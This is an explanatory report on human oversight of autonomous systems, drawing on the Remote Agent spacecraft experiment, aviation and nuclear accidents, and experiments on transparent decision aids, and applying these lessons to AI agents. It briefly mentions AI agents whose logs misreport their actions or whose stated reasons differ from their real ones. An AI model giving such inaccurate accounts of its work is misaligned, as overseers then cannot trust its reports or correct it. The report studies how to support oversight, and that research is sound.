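# Interfaces for diagnosing and correcting autonomous systems, and what they contribute to human oversight

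## What it means to supervise a machine that acts on its own

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions for some time without a person deciding each one. Examples include autopilots, warehouse robots, some weapons, and AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that use software tools to pursue a task over many steps. Such systems normally have an operator, who is responsible for them while they run. Operators may be trained professionals or ordinary users who want a program to book a trip or fix some code. Part of the operator's job is oversight, which means watching the system to detect and correct unwanted behaviour.

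Operators supervise an autonomous machine through an interface, the hardware and software that let a person see and change what a system does. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), written for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, lists buttons, control panels, dashboards and touchscreens among the parts of an interface. Operators use these to enter commands and settings and to receive information about their effects. When the machine is far away, the operator has no other contact with it.

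Much of what researchers know about supervising machines comes from older automated equipment, such as aircraft autopilots and power plants. Puscas distinguishes automation, which is deterministic and predictable, from autonomy, which is less so, but adds that operators often cannot see the difference and may run into very similar problems with both. This report therefore treats the older evidence as relevant to autonomous systems.

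### Remote Agent, May 1999

Remote Agent, an early and unusually well-documented case, was an AI program that NASA engineers put in control of the Deep Space 1 probe for a few days in May 1999. Ground teams normally steer a probe by writing long lists of timed commands. According to the project's own report, *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000), Remote Agent took goals instead. A goal could be as general as photographing certain asteroids over the next week and running the engine 90% of the time. One part of the program made a plan, a second turned the plan into commands, and a third compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to work out which components had failed. The engineers tested this third part with simulated faults, including a broken sensor on a healthy device. *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, a news release from JPL, the laboratory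 that flew the probe, compares the problem to a car's engine warning light, which can come on because of a fault in the engine or in the light's own sensor.

While the program ran, the probe sent telemetry (measurements and status messages) to the ground over a link of about four kilobits a second. It sent a packet for each significant event, such as the planner finishing, a step of the plan beginning, a valve going from normal to possibly stuck, or one part of the program passing a message to another. Separate "heartbeat" signals confirmed that the parts were still running. On the ground, one display listed the packets as coloured lines of text, another drew the plan as a timeline, and a third showed a schematic of the spacecraft with permanently failed components in red.

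The run began on Monday 17 May. Around seven the next morning, the team saw that the program had not shut off the ion engine when it should have. They could quickly tell from the telemetry that the program had stopped executing its plan altogether, rather than missing a single command, though it had neither crashed nor abandoned the plan. Nobody had foreseen this kind of failure. The engineers sent the program low-level commands to get more information, and ended the experiment once they had enough.

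By late afternoon they had found the cause. Two threads, parts of the program that run at the same time, could reach the same section of code in either order, and a safeguard that should have kept them apart was missing. If the wrong thread got there first, each would wait indefinitely for a signal from the other. This had never happened on the ground, despite thousands of chances.

After the diagnosis, the engineers wrote a patch. They also spent about ten hours overnight designing and testing a new six-hour run to cover the remaining objectives. The managers of Deep Space 1 accepted the new run but rejected the patch because it had not been tested enough. They preferred to run with a known bug that was unlikely to recur in six hours than to install a fix with unknown side effects. The team prepared a fallback procedure in case the bug did recur.

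The second run, on Friday, had a different fault. A message about the engine's state never reached Remote Agent, so the program's estimate of that state was wrong from then on. The error did no harm, and the program completed its remaining objectives. Bernard and colleagues could quickly tell that the message had either not been sent or not arrived, but they never found out why. They also acknowledge that the timeline display, which its designers had built for debugging, did not handle missing packets properly and showed some false conclusions about the plan's progress.

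### The control loop and the person outside it

The problem in both runs was a mismatch between what should have been happening and what was. Control engineers describe handling such mismatches as a loop. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the cognitive scientist Norman (1989) writes that the loop needs a desired state, a means of moving the system towards it, and feedback, so that someone or something can compare the actual state with the desired one and correct the difference.

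A pilot flying by hand wants to hold 10,000 metres, and the altimeter reads 9,950. If r is the desired state and y the actual one, the error is e = r − y, here 50 metres. The pilot raises the nose a little, reads the altimeter again, and keeps adjusting until e is close to zero. An autopilot runs this feedback loop without the pilot, who now sets the altitude and watches. People describe an operator in this position as "out of the loop", though Norman blames the resulting accidents on missing feedback rather than on automation itself.

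Remote Agent worked on the same principle with more complicated states. Its designers defined a goal as a state that the program must maintain for a given time. If the goal was to keep a device on and the device went off, the program issued whatever commands would turn it on again. The lost message on Friday damaged only one part of this loop, the reading of the actual state. If a controller has the wrong value for y, it can keep correcting for an error that does not exist, even when the rest of the loop works properly.

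Supervisory control is the standard name for the human side of this arrangement. In the strict sense defined by Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, people set the initial conditions, make occasional adjustments and receive information from a computer that closes the control loop through its own sensors and effectors. The term comes from an analogy with managing staff, who turn general directives into detailed actions and report summaries back to their manager. It also covers very simple cases. A lift operator who presses "door open" for an approaching passenger is overriding an automatic process without a sophisticated interface.

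Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of five steps:

1. planning, which includes setting subgoals;
2. instructing the computer;
3. monitoring what it does and making small adjustments;
4. intervening when necessary;
5. learning from the experience, so as to plan better.

These steps run at different speeds. Small adjustments happen within the monitoring step, with little delay. An intervention leads back to new instructions after a longer interval, and what the supervisor learns changes the plans later still. Another version of the list, from HFES, the professional society for human factors research, adds a step for diagnosing problems between monitoring and intervening. The Remote Agent case suggests that this step should be listed separately, since diagnosis took up most of that Tuesday.

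The machine closes a fast control loop, and the person closes a slower one around it. In the slower loop, the desired state is what the operator wants, and the actual state is, for practical purposes, what the interface displays. Sheridan and Hennessy note that because supervisors always see and act through the computer, they may be unable to tell whether it is checking the results of its actions or just sending commands.

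### Situation awareness

An operator needs what is usually called situation awareness. The human factors researcher Mica Endsley divides it into three levels, which Puscas adopts: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean for one's goals, and projecting what will happen next. For the Remote Agent team on Tuesday morning, the first level was noticing that the engine was still running. The second was realising that the program had stopped executing its plan but was otherwise healthy. The third was judging what would happen if they left it alone. The spacecraft was in no immediate danger, so they had time for the rest of the work.

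An operator can have the first level of situation awareness without the second. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, for a fighter jet and shot it down. Puscas attributes the mistake partly to overconfidence in the ship's combat system and partly to an overcomplicated display, which gave the controllers the false impression that the aircraft was descending towards them. The crew had the data but misinterpreted it. Putting more information on the screen therefore doesn't necessarily improve situation awareness, and could reduce it.

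### Degrees of autonomy

Researchers have used scales for decades to grade how closely people supervise machines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales back to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea vehicles. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) proposes five levels, each named after the role left to the user.

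| User's role | How the work is divided | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user directs every action; the agent acts on command | Decide each step |
| Collaborator | User and agent plan and act together | Edit the agent's work or take it over at any point |
| Consultant | The agent leads and consults the user | Supply expertise and preferences |
| Approver | The agent works alone until it fails, reaches a risky state or needs permission | Approve or refuse, and set the conditions for asking in advance |
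| Observer | The agent plans and does everything | Read activity logs and use an emergency off switch |

These terms can mislead because their meanings vary. "Operator" here means the closest form of supervision, but in the wider sense used above, every person in the table is an operator. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, includes another scale in which "consultant" is the AI's role, not the user's, so the same word describes nearly opposite arrangements.

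A machine's level of autonomy can also change during operation. Remote Agent's operators could have it run a traditional sequence of commands, send it a plan they had made on the ground, or give it goals and let it do its own planning. When it stalled, they moved down the scale and issued low-level commands. A single number on a scale does not capture the operator's ability to change levels through the interface.

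### Know, see, stop, undo

When an autonomous system fails, there are four things its operator may or may not be able to do:

- **Know** that something has gone wrong.
- **See** what has gone wrong, and where.
- **Stop** the system, or at least the part that is failing.
- **Undo** what it has already done.

The Remote Agent team could notice that something had gone wrong because they had predictions to check against. Before the flight, they had generated a file of the actions the program would take and the commands it would issue, so that the right specialists could be at their desks. Finding out what had gone wrong took most of a day and involved reading the event packets and requesting extra data from the spacecraft. Stopping the program was easy. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that a single command could disable all of it, and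 that tight control over its activity helped to convince the Deep Space 1 project that ground controllers could easily take the spacecraft back. The program's actions could not always be fully undone, because controllers can correct a probe's course later but cannot replace the propellant it has burned.

*Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on safety-critical industries, groups these abilities into two requirements. "Epistemic access" is enough knowledge to understand what the system is doing, which covers knowing and seeing. "Causal power" is the ability to intervene, which covers stopping and undoing. The finer division is still useful because a user can have some of these abilities without the others. A user with an off switch and an unreadable log can stop an agent but can't tell whether it needs stopping. A user who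 reads an excellent log the next morning can see everything the agent did, but too late to change it. The review also cites research on automated cars in which people often needed around 27 seconds to get back from another task before they could take over, by which time the brake may well be useless.

What each of these abilities requires, from the interface and from the person using it, is the question for everything that follows.

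### How an AI agent differs from an autopilot

The control loop requires someone to state what they want precisely enough to compare it with what they have. This is trivial for an autopilot, where the desired state is an altitude or a heading. It was harder for Remote Agent, whose goals were more abstract, and Bernard and colleagues call writing them a "black art" that only one or two people on the team could perform. With language models, anyone can now set an agent a task in a sentence. But a request such as "find out why sales fell and fix the report" doesn't specify a desired state (r) precisely enough to compare with the actual one (y). Users may discover what they meant only when they see a result they dislike. Even with a perfect display, it is then difficult to know that something has gone wrong, because an agent can finish every step without an error message and still have done the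 wrong thing.

The supervisors differ too. The Remote Agent team had built the program, held two dress rehearsals with the flight controllers and watched the real run around the clock. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires interfaces that are readily understandable to "trained operators", and Puscas considers it a basic requirement that operators form a good mental model of the system before using it. The user of an AI agent often has no training and only a vague idea of where the agent tends to fail, but may know the task well. An accountant who gives an agent a set of accounts, for example, is an expert in accounting with little experience of agents.

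The last difference is that an AI agent can describe in plain language what it is doing and why, which no autopilot does, and a person with no training can read the description. This seems to compensate for the other two differences, but the description is itself an output of the supervised system and can be wrong when the other outputs are wrong. Remote Agent is a modest precedent. Besides their technical displays, the engineers built a tool that turned events on the spacecraft into simple English and emailed the result to some 2,000 subscribers. Because they were short of time, they designed it only for the planned run, including its simulated faults. When the program actually stalled, the English summaries did not accurately describe the problem, and the engineers worked it out from the packets.

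## Feedback: what an operator needs to be told while the system runs

Feedback is information about a system's actual state that the operator receives while the system is running. Norman's 1989 paper, which describes the control loop, is mainly an argument about what happens when feedback is missing. It was a reply to people who blamed aircraft and power plant accidents on "overautomation", meaning that machines had taken over too much of the work.

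### Norman's argument

The argument has five premises:

1. Automatic equipment sometimes fails, or meets events that its designers did not foresee. If it never did, nobody would need an operator.
2. An operator who has to take over needs to know already roughly what state the system is in, because there may be no time to find out.
3. Operators who no longer do the work by hand can learn that state only from what the system, its surroundings and their instructions show them.
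4. Automatic equipment usually corrects disturbances without drawing attention to the fact.
5. Designers have little reason to change this, because the equipment works just as well without telling anyone.

The operator's knowledge therefore goes out of date while a problem develops, and the equipment fails when the operator is least ready to take over. Norman illustrates the third premise with a paper mill. Its operators used to walk the floor, where they could smell, hear and feel the process, but later they sat above it in a soundproof glass room with meters that gave them less information.

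Someone could accept all of this and still blame automation, concluding that people should go back to doing the work themselves. To blame inadequate feedback instead, Norman also has to show that people lose track in the same way without automation, and that they would keep track if the automation kept them informed. He supports these claims with three incidents and two thought experiments.

### Three flights

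In February 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outer right engine lost power. According to Norman, the autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust until it could do no more, and the crew then had too little time to work out the problem. The aircraft rolled over and fell 31,500 feet before the captain recovered it.

The NTSB's official investigation, *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), supports the part about the autopilot but not the part about time. The autopilot had no access to the rudder, so it could steer against the dead engine only by turning the control wheel. The wheel was about 7 degrees to the left when the engine flamed out, about 20 degrees half a minute later, and 22.9 degrees, the most the autopilot could apply, after a minute. Throughout that minute the aircraft stayed banked at about 3 degrees. It then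 began to roll the other way, and was banked 64 degrees to the right by the time the captain disconnected the autopilot, just over two minutes after the flameout.

The flight engineer had told the captain about the engine, and the NTSB concluded that the crew had more than enough time to prevent the upset. But the captain didn't know how much the autopilot was correcting, because he didn't regularly look at the wheel and was absorbed in the falling airspeed. He also missed the growing bank, and this is harder to blame on the autopilot because the bank was shown on the instrument next to the airspeed indicator. The NTSB blamed the accident mainly on his preoccupation and poor monitoring, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor, though it also said that the autopilot "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control.

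Norman's second case involves no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed while approaching an airport on Cape Cod. The first officer had said they were too low, but the captain had not replied. The captain was incapacitated, possibly already dead of a heart attack. But he was the president of the airline, had just hired the first officer, often flew low and hardly ever answered such calls. Because he was usually silent, his silence carried almost no information. In an earlier simulator study by United Airlines, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the simulated flights hit the ground. The other crew members needed between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise the problem and correct it.

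The third flight ended better. Shortly after a three-engined airliner levelled off at 35,000 feet, the second officer, who managed the fuel, mentioned that the level in tank 3 was falling although he was feeding all the engines from tank 2. The captain sent him to look at the wing from a cabin window. While he was away, the captain noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right and told the first officer to disconnect the autopilot. The aircraft started to roll, which confirmed that it was out of balance, and the second officer came back to report fuel streaming off the wing. The autopilot had been holding up the heavier side unnoticed. The second officer had not known what was wrong, but his remark was enough to make the others look.

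### Handing over to an autopilot or to a colleague

Norman builds two thought experiments on the fuel leak. In the first, a captain hands control to the autopilot and a slow leak begins. The autopilot corrects for it, and the crew find out only by chance. In the second, the captain hands control to the first officer, who flies by hand. From the captain's point of view, the flying is equally "automated" in both cases, since someone or something else is doing it. But Norman expects the first officer to say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the crew would start looking for the cause much earlier.

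If that is right, the commentary makes the difference, since the captain gives up the same amount of control either way. The Cape Cod crash fits this explanation, because a human colleague gave no commentary there. Norman concludes that automation causes trouble when its ability is intermediate, so that it can take over routine work but can neither handle every abnormality nor report what it is doing. He would make it either simpler or more capable.

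### Showing effort as well as error

A simple model shows why a silent controller is hard to supervise. Suppose a disturbance starts at zero and grows by 1 unit a minute, and the controller can offset at most 20 units. The visible error, which is the disturbance minus the correction, stays at zero for the first 20 minutes and then grows by 1 unit a minute.

| Minute | Disturbance | Correction | Visible error | Capacity in use |
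|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 19 | 19 | 19 | 0 | 95% |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| 21 | 21 | 20 | 1 | 100% |
| 25 | 25 | 20 | 5 | 100% |

The controller keeps the error at zero until it reaches the limit of its capacity, so an operator who watches only the error sees no sign of a problem for twenty minutes. An alarm on the error, however sensitive, cannot sound before then. An alert at half of the controller's capacity would sound at minute 10 and leave the operator ten minutes to find the cause.

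Simply switching the controller off is also dangerous in the model, because an operator who does so at minute 20 has to supply 20 units of correction at once. Something similar happened on the 747 when the captain disconnected the autopilot and the wheel returned to centre within a few seconds.

Real disturbances rarely grow so evenly. On the 747, the wheel passed half of the autopilot's range between half a minute and a minute before it reached the limit, so an alert at that point would have given much less than ten minutes' warning. It would still have come at least a minute and a half before the captain took over. A fixed threshold can also raise false alarms. If the disturbance grew to 12 units and stopped there, the alert would sound even though the controller could cope indefinitely. A display of effort over time would show the operator whether the disturbance was still growing or had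 levelled off.

Norman admits that any competent programmer could build such a monitor for one known problem, such as a turning wheel or a draining tank. The hard part is detecting the next problem, which will involve a different system and a slightly different anomaly.

### Commands, available data and alarms

Designers tend to leave out feedback about how hard the system is working. An interface can also show operators something that looks like feedback but isn't.

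Operators can easily mistake a report that the system has sent a command for a report that the command has worked. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve in the cooling system of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant opened, as it should have, and then failed to close. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light in the control room showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The operators thought it meant that the valve had closed, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A misleading water level also led them to think that the system was too full, so they cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The commission concluded that if the operators had left the supply alone, the reactor core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open.

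The plant had installed the light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. The light was meant to improve the interface, but it made the operators more confident of something false. In control-loop terms, they mistook a command for a measurement of the valve's state. Software can lead people to make the same mistake, as with the AI agent's log that misreported a shopping cart (see the section on diagnosis).

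Operators can also fail to notice available data. Norman's example is the turned wheel. While writing the paper, he took part in an informal re-enactment of the fuel leak in a NASA flight simulator. The second officer again failed to notice the wheel, although he had read the report of the original incident. At Three Mile Island, some important indicators were on the back of the control panel. Others were visible but easy to explain away. The pipe below the relief valve was hot enough to suggest that the valve was open, but the operators were used to high readings there because of a small leak, and they put the rest down to leftover heat.

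Alarms are the usual remedy for unnoticed data. But a typical alarm shows only that one measurement has crossed its threshold. It doesn't show how fast the measurement is changing, how much margin is left, or whether twenty other alarms have the same cause. A single fault in a large plant can push many measurements past their thresholds within minutes, causing what engineers call an alarm flood. More than 100 alarms went off early in the Three Mile Island accident. The operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones, and one said later that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. The printer that listed the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed.

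The problem grew as control rooms moved to computers. On the old panels, each alarm took up space and needed its own wiring, so engineers sometimes had to remove one to add another. With software they could add an alarm by typing in a number, and many plants ended up with alarms on nearly everything.

In *The Human Side of Automation* (2014), a talk about self-driving cars, Norman warns that too many signals are worse than too few. His example of a better design is a parking sensor that beeps faster as the car gets closer to an obstacle, so the driver can track the distance continuously without looking at anything. This works only when few other alerts in the car are beeping.

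### Mode errors and the Strasbourg crash

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 flown by the French airline Air Inter was approaching Strasbourg on autopilot. Pilots could set the descent as an angle in degrees or as a speed in feet per minute. Both settings used the same knob and appeared in the same small window, and a button switched between them. The captain had planned a descent at 3.3 degrees, which the window would have shown as "-3.3". According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airbus A320-111*, the crew probably had the autopilot in the other mode, where "-33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, roughly three times as steep as they intended. About 45 seconds after the descent began, the aircraft hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board.

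A mode is a state of a machine that determines how it interprets an input. A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the machine's current mode. Typing a password with caps lock on is a harmless example. Automation surprise is a broader term, which Barshi, writing about aviation, uses for situations in which the automation behaves in ways its supervisor didn't expect. Mode errors are a common cause, but some systems also change modes on their own, and pilots then ask what the aircraft is doing and how it got into this mode. A mode error doesn't always surprise the operator soon enough to help. About 15 seconds before the impact, the Air Inter captain remarked that they needed to watch the descent, but neither pilot tried to stop it.

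An effort display would not have helped this crew, because the autopilot was following its target closely and without strain. The target itself was wrong, so the aircraft was far from the state the pilots wanted even though it was close to the one the autopilot was set to reach. Feedback therefore has to include the machine's current target. On the 747 the missing information was how much more the autopilot could do, and at Three Mile Island it was the actual position of a valve.

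The A320 displayed its active mode near the number in the window and again on the main flight display. European certification rules required the mode to be displayed and ruled out relying on the position of the selector button. The French Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (2022), an English text of findings from the early 1990s, criticises the use of small letters and digits that pilots had to look at directly and decode. A crew could misread them at a glance. A map showed the aircraft's horizontal position, but nothing comparable showed its height above the terrain. Both pilots were concentrating on their horizontal track.

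The manufacturer later changed the window to show four digits for vertical speed, so that "-33" became "-3300". This added almost no information, since the mode was already displayed, but it made the two settings much harder to confuse. The investigators could not prove that the old design caused the crash. However, they found that crews often made this kind of error in training, which suggests that the problem was not limited to these two pilots, who were both new to the A320 and communicated badly.

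The same crash is a good argument against dismissing alarms. Many airliners already carried a ground-proximity warning system, which sounds when an aircraft is about to fly into terrain. Air Inter had tested early versions in the 1970s, found that they gave too many nuisance warnings, and had not installed one on its A320s. In the United States, airliners flew into terrain an average of 2.8 times a year in the five years before 1975. The FAA reports that after airlines installed the system, there were no such crashes in 1975, two in each of the next two years, and one in 1978. A crude alarm for one deadly and easily defined condition can be worth having even if it is sometimes wrong, but alarms become a poor substitute for feedback when designers use them for everything.

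Automation surprises still happen. Barshi cites a 2024 work by the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who describe some automation as "strong, silent, and wrong". In seminar slides, Woods (2025) extends the warning to AI agents, arguing that misbehaviour has larger consequences as people delegate more authority to more capable software.

### If the information was there all along

Norman concedes that none of his three crews technically lacked information, which seems to undercut his argument. The autopilot turned the wheel in front of the pilots, and the Cape Cod first officer could have seen that the approach was too steep and too fast. Norman adds that nobody yet knew how to present feedback well, and that existing attempts either told people too little or annoyed them with constant comments.

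Norman's argument depends on what "feedback" means. His own cases refute it if feedback is any information available in the cockpit, because the crews had that information. If feedback is only what the operator notices and understands in time, the argument risks being true by definition, since any operator who missed the trouble would count as lacking feedback.

The thought experiments make a testable prediction. With the same instruments, crews should detect a hidden disturbance sooner when the controller reports its rising effort than when it corrects silently. Norman planned a formal experiment on this, but when he wrote the paper, his evidence was the informal simulator session. That session showed that a turned wheel is easy to miss, but not that a report would have fixed the problem. The section on transparency covers experiments on a related idea, displaying a system's reasons.

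A rival explanation is that people are bad at watching machines, however good the display is. The NTSB cited research to this effect in its report on the 747, and suggested that the captain would probably have been more alert to the growing imbalance if he had been flying by hand and making the corrections himself. On this view, automation itself is partly to blame, because it takes away a task that forced the pilot to pay attention.

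By 2014 Norman had moved some way towards this position. *The Human Side of Automation* says that more than fifty years of studies show even highly trained people failing when they have to monitor for long periods and then take control quickly. He still wants a car to tell its driver when the automation is nearing its limits, but he also wants drivers to keep making high-level decisions about where to go and how fast, so that they are never just monitoring. This amounts to admitting that feedback alone is not enough. The original claim still holds in a narrower form, which is that silent compensation deprives operators of a useful warning, and designers can often restore that warning without giving up the automation.

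Language models have made it easier to produce the general commentary that Norman thought out of reach in 1989, but it is still unclear which remarks are worth making.

### Observability and directability

Cognitive engineers, who study how people think and work with complex equipment, have a more precise way to describe what Norman wanted. David Woods, Klaus Christoffersen and Gary Klein helped develop the distinction between the availability of data and observability, which depends on how much mental work it takes to get meaning out of the data. Observability therefore depends on the particular observer and their situation as well as the display.

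The control wheel in the fuel leak shows the difference. It was turned to the right for some time, and nobody noticed until the captain looked around the cockpit after the second officer's remark. The wheel had not changed, but he now had a reason to look and some idea of what an abnormality would mean. A pilot flying by hand would have found the turned wheel hard to ignore.

This also resolves Norman's difficulty over definitions. Designers can specify in advance who will use a display, what else those people will be doing and how quickly they need to notice a change. They can then test whether users notice in time, which can't be established by inspecting the display alone. The Commission of Investigation took a similar view when it asked for certification rules to recommend experiments on how crews interact with automatic equipment. The rule the A320 had met required only that the mode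 be displayed.

McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018) turn these ideas into requirements for designers in *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*. They call a system observable if its human partner can see what it is doing relative to the progress of the task and can understand enough about the sources and calculations behind its recommendations. Their predictability requirement extends this to the future, covering what the system plans to do and what will happen if things continue as they are. They list directing attention as a separate requirement, which a system does not meet if it shows an important change on the screen but leaves someone to find it.

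Directability is the matching requirement for control. McDermott and colleagues define it as people's ability to easily redirect a system's resources, activities and priorities, which includes stopping it, changing its level of autonomy and taking over by hand. Observability and directability depend on each other. The crew with the fuel leak disconnected their autopilot to find out what it had been masking, so taking control also gave them information. They already suspected an imbalance and were ready for the aircraft to roll. The captain of the 747 disconnected his autopilot just as easily, to lower the nose faster, but he didn't know it was holding the wheel hard over and lost control of the aircraft within seconds.

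## Transparency: showing the system's goals, reasons and forecasts

Norman wanted automatic equipment to report how hard it was working. Transparency goes further by showing the operator a system's goals, reasons and expected results, so that the operator can judge what the system does as well as notice it.

Transparency also has a nearly opposite sense. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of experiments on safety-critical work, distinguishes "seeing into" a system from "seeing through" it. People who steer a robot by remote control see through it if the delay is short and the picture and touch feedback are good enough for them to handle a distant object as if they were touching it directly. Operators see into a system when it shows them what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. The silent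 autopilot on the 747 was transparent in neither sense, because it hid both its own corrections and the pull of the dead engine. From here on, "transparency" means seeing into a system.

### The three levels

The most common guide for designers is the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) describes the model's three levels of information, which are based on the three levels of situation awareness.

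Suppose an operator has to send either an aerial drone or a ground drone to search an area, and a decision aid recommends the aerial one. The numbers in this example are invented, but the layout follows the experiments described below.

| Level | What the system displays | What the operator would see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and intended action | Send the aerial drone. Arrival time counts for 80% of the choice, detectability and fuel for 10% each. |
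| 2 | Its reasons, including the conditions it took into account | The aerial drone is better on time and poorer on detectability and fuel. Conditions considered on its route: none. |
| 3 | The results it expects and how uncertain they are | The aerial drone should arrive in 20 minutes, the ground drone in 28. The wind forecast is uncertain. |

Now suppose the map shows a thunderstorm that will add 14 minutes to the aerial drone's trip, but the aid has overlooked it. The aerial drone will actually take 34 minutes, so the ground drone is the better choice. An operator with only level 1 has to work this out from the map. With level 2, the operator can find the mistake faster by comparing the aid's list of conditions with the map. But the display doesn't flag the mistake, and the forecast at level 3 looks just as precise as a correct one. The extra information makes checking easier, but it may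 also make the aid more convincing to operators who don't check.

The aid in this example at least displays the reasoning it actually used, as the aids in the drone experiments did. An AI agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones, which is a separate problem (see the section on reading a model's internal state).

### Displaying the task instead of the system

Ecological interface design, which grew out of the work of the engineer Jens Rasmussen, starts from the task. The designer works out how the physical world limits the operator's choices and displays those limits directly. For the two drones, the interface could shade the part of the map each one could reach in time, given its fuel and the weather. The storm would shrink the aerial drone's area whether or not the aid had accounted for it. For the airliner with the fuel leak, the interface could compare the fuel in the tanks with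 the fuel loaded minus the fuel burned. Any gap would mean fuel was going somewhere it shouldn't, and the crew could see this without knowing anything about the autopilot.

Rasmussen and his colleague Kim Vicente also called such an interface "transparent", but they meant something closer to seeing through it. An ecological display shows the operator facts that can be used to check the aid's recommendation, whereas a display of the aid's reasoning shows an account that itself has to be checked against the facts. An error in the aid doesn't by itself make the ecological display wrong, but the display depends on accurate sensors and on designers who know the constraints well enough to draw them. That is easier for fuel and weather than for tasks not governed by physical laws. Designers can also combine the approaches. Boyce and colleagues used Rasmussen's ideas about how people interpret signs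 and symbols to draw the displays for their test of the three-level model. The experiments below mostly concern displays of a system's own state and reasoning.

### The drone experiments

Shayne Loft, Monica Tatasciore and colleagues have run versions of the drone task for several years, mostly with students. Participants see a map with two vehicles, their scores for arrival time, detectability and fuel, and symbols for conditions such as rain. The aid recommends one vehicle as plan A. Participants accept it or choose plan B, and then learn which was right. The low-transparency display shows how heavily the aid weights each score. The high-transparency display also shows which vehicle the aid rates better on each score, and bar charts of its calculations with a symbol for every condition it took into account.

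In the version by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 students each completed 200 missions, half with each display. The aid was right 75% of the time. These are the averages for the 64 students who saw no extra information about the aid's confidence:

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
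| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time taken for a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Trust in the aid, from 1 to 5 | 2.29 | 2.58 |

The aid gave correct advice in 75 of 100 missions and wrong advice in the other 25. With the low-transparency display, students made about 82 right decisions, accepting good advice 64 times and rejecting bad advice 18 times. With the high-transparency display, they made 86 or 87 right decisions because they accepted good advice more often. They still rejected bad advice only 18 times, so they accepted it about seven times with either display.

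The usual statistics can hide this. Researchers often summarise such data with two measures from signal detection theory. Let H be the share of correct advice that people accept and F the share of wrong advice that they accept. Sensitivity, the ability to tell good advice from bad, is d′ = z(H) − z(F), and bias is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A negative c means a tendency to agree. With the low-transparency averages, H is 0.85 and F is 0.28, so d′ is 1.62 and c is −0.23. With the high-transparency averages, H is 0.91 and F is 0.27, so d′ is 1.95 and c is −0.36. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft calculate the measures for each person before averaging and get a similar rise in d′, from 1.79 to 2.18. Sensitivity rises even though people catch almost no more mistakes, because d′ also goes up when they accept more good advice.

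*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pools six of the group's experiments and finds the same pattern. Higher transparency led people to accept more of the correct advice, decide faster, report less workload and trust the aid more. It also made them more inclined to agree with the aid, and they did not reject more of the wrong advice. In an earlier drone experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, cited by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, people given more transparency rejected less of the wrong advice.

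In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave 193 people an aid that was either 65% or 90% reliable, and compared medium with high transparency. With medium transparency, people made less use of correct advice from the less reliable aid. High transparency removed this difference, presumably because people could judge each recommendation separately instead of going by the aid's record. It didn't protect as well against too much trust. With high transparency, people rejected 76% of the wrong advice from the less reliable aid but only 65% from the more reliable one. The statistical evidence for this drop is weaker, since it comes from one planned comparison, but the drop is what one would expect if people look less closely at the reasons of an aid that is usually right.

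Time pressure is another obstacle. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds. Transparency improved accuracy overall but did not make up for the accuracy lost under the shorter limit.

People may also rely on an explanation instead of checking the advice. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), participants could verify the advice with a calculator, at a small financial penalty. With higher transparency they used the calculator less, and their decisions were no more accurate. Loft and colleagues count the reduced checking as a benefit because it saved time. That is reasonable if the goal is to reach the same accuracy with less effort, but the reduced checking does not improve oversight.

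Two attempts to make people use the information more carefully failed. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues let 73 students in one experiment and 88 in another choose when to see the detailed display, hoping that people would pay more attention to information they had asked for. The students chose it on 39% and 43% of missions. In the first experiment, they chose it more often for missions they considered difficult, but no more often when a mistake would cost them more money. Their decisions were no better than with a fixed display. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), the interface prompted participants to take their time and check carefully whenever their trust seemed inappropriate, but this did not improve their accuracy.

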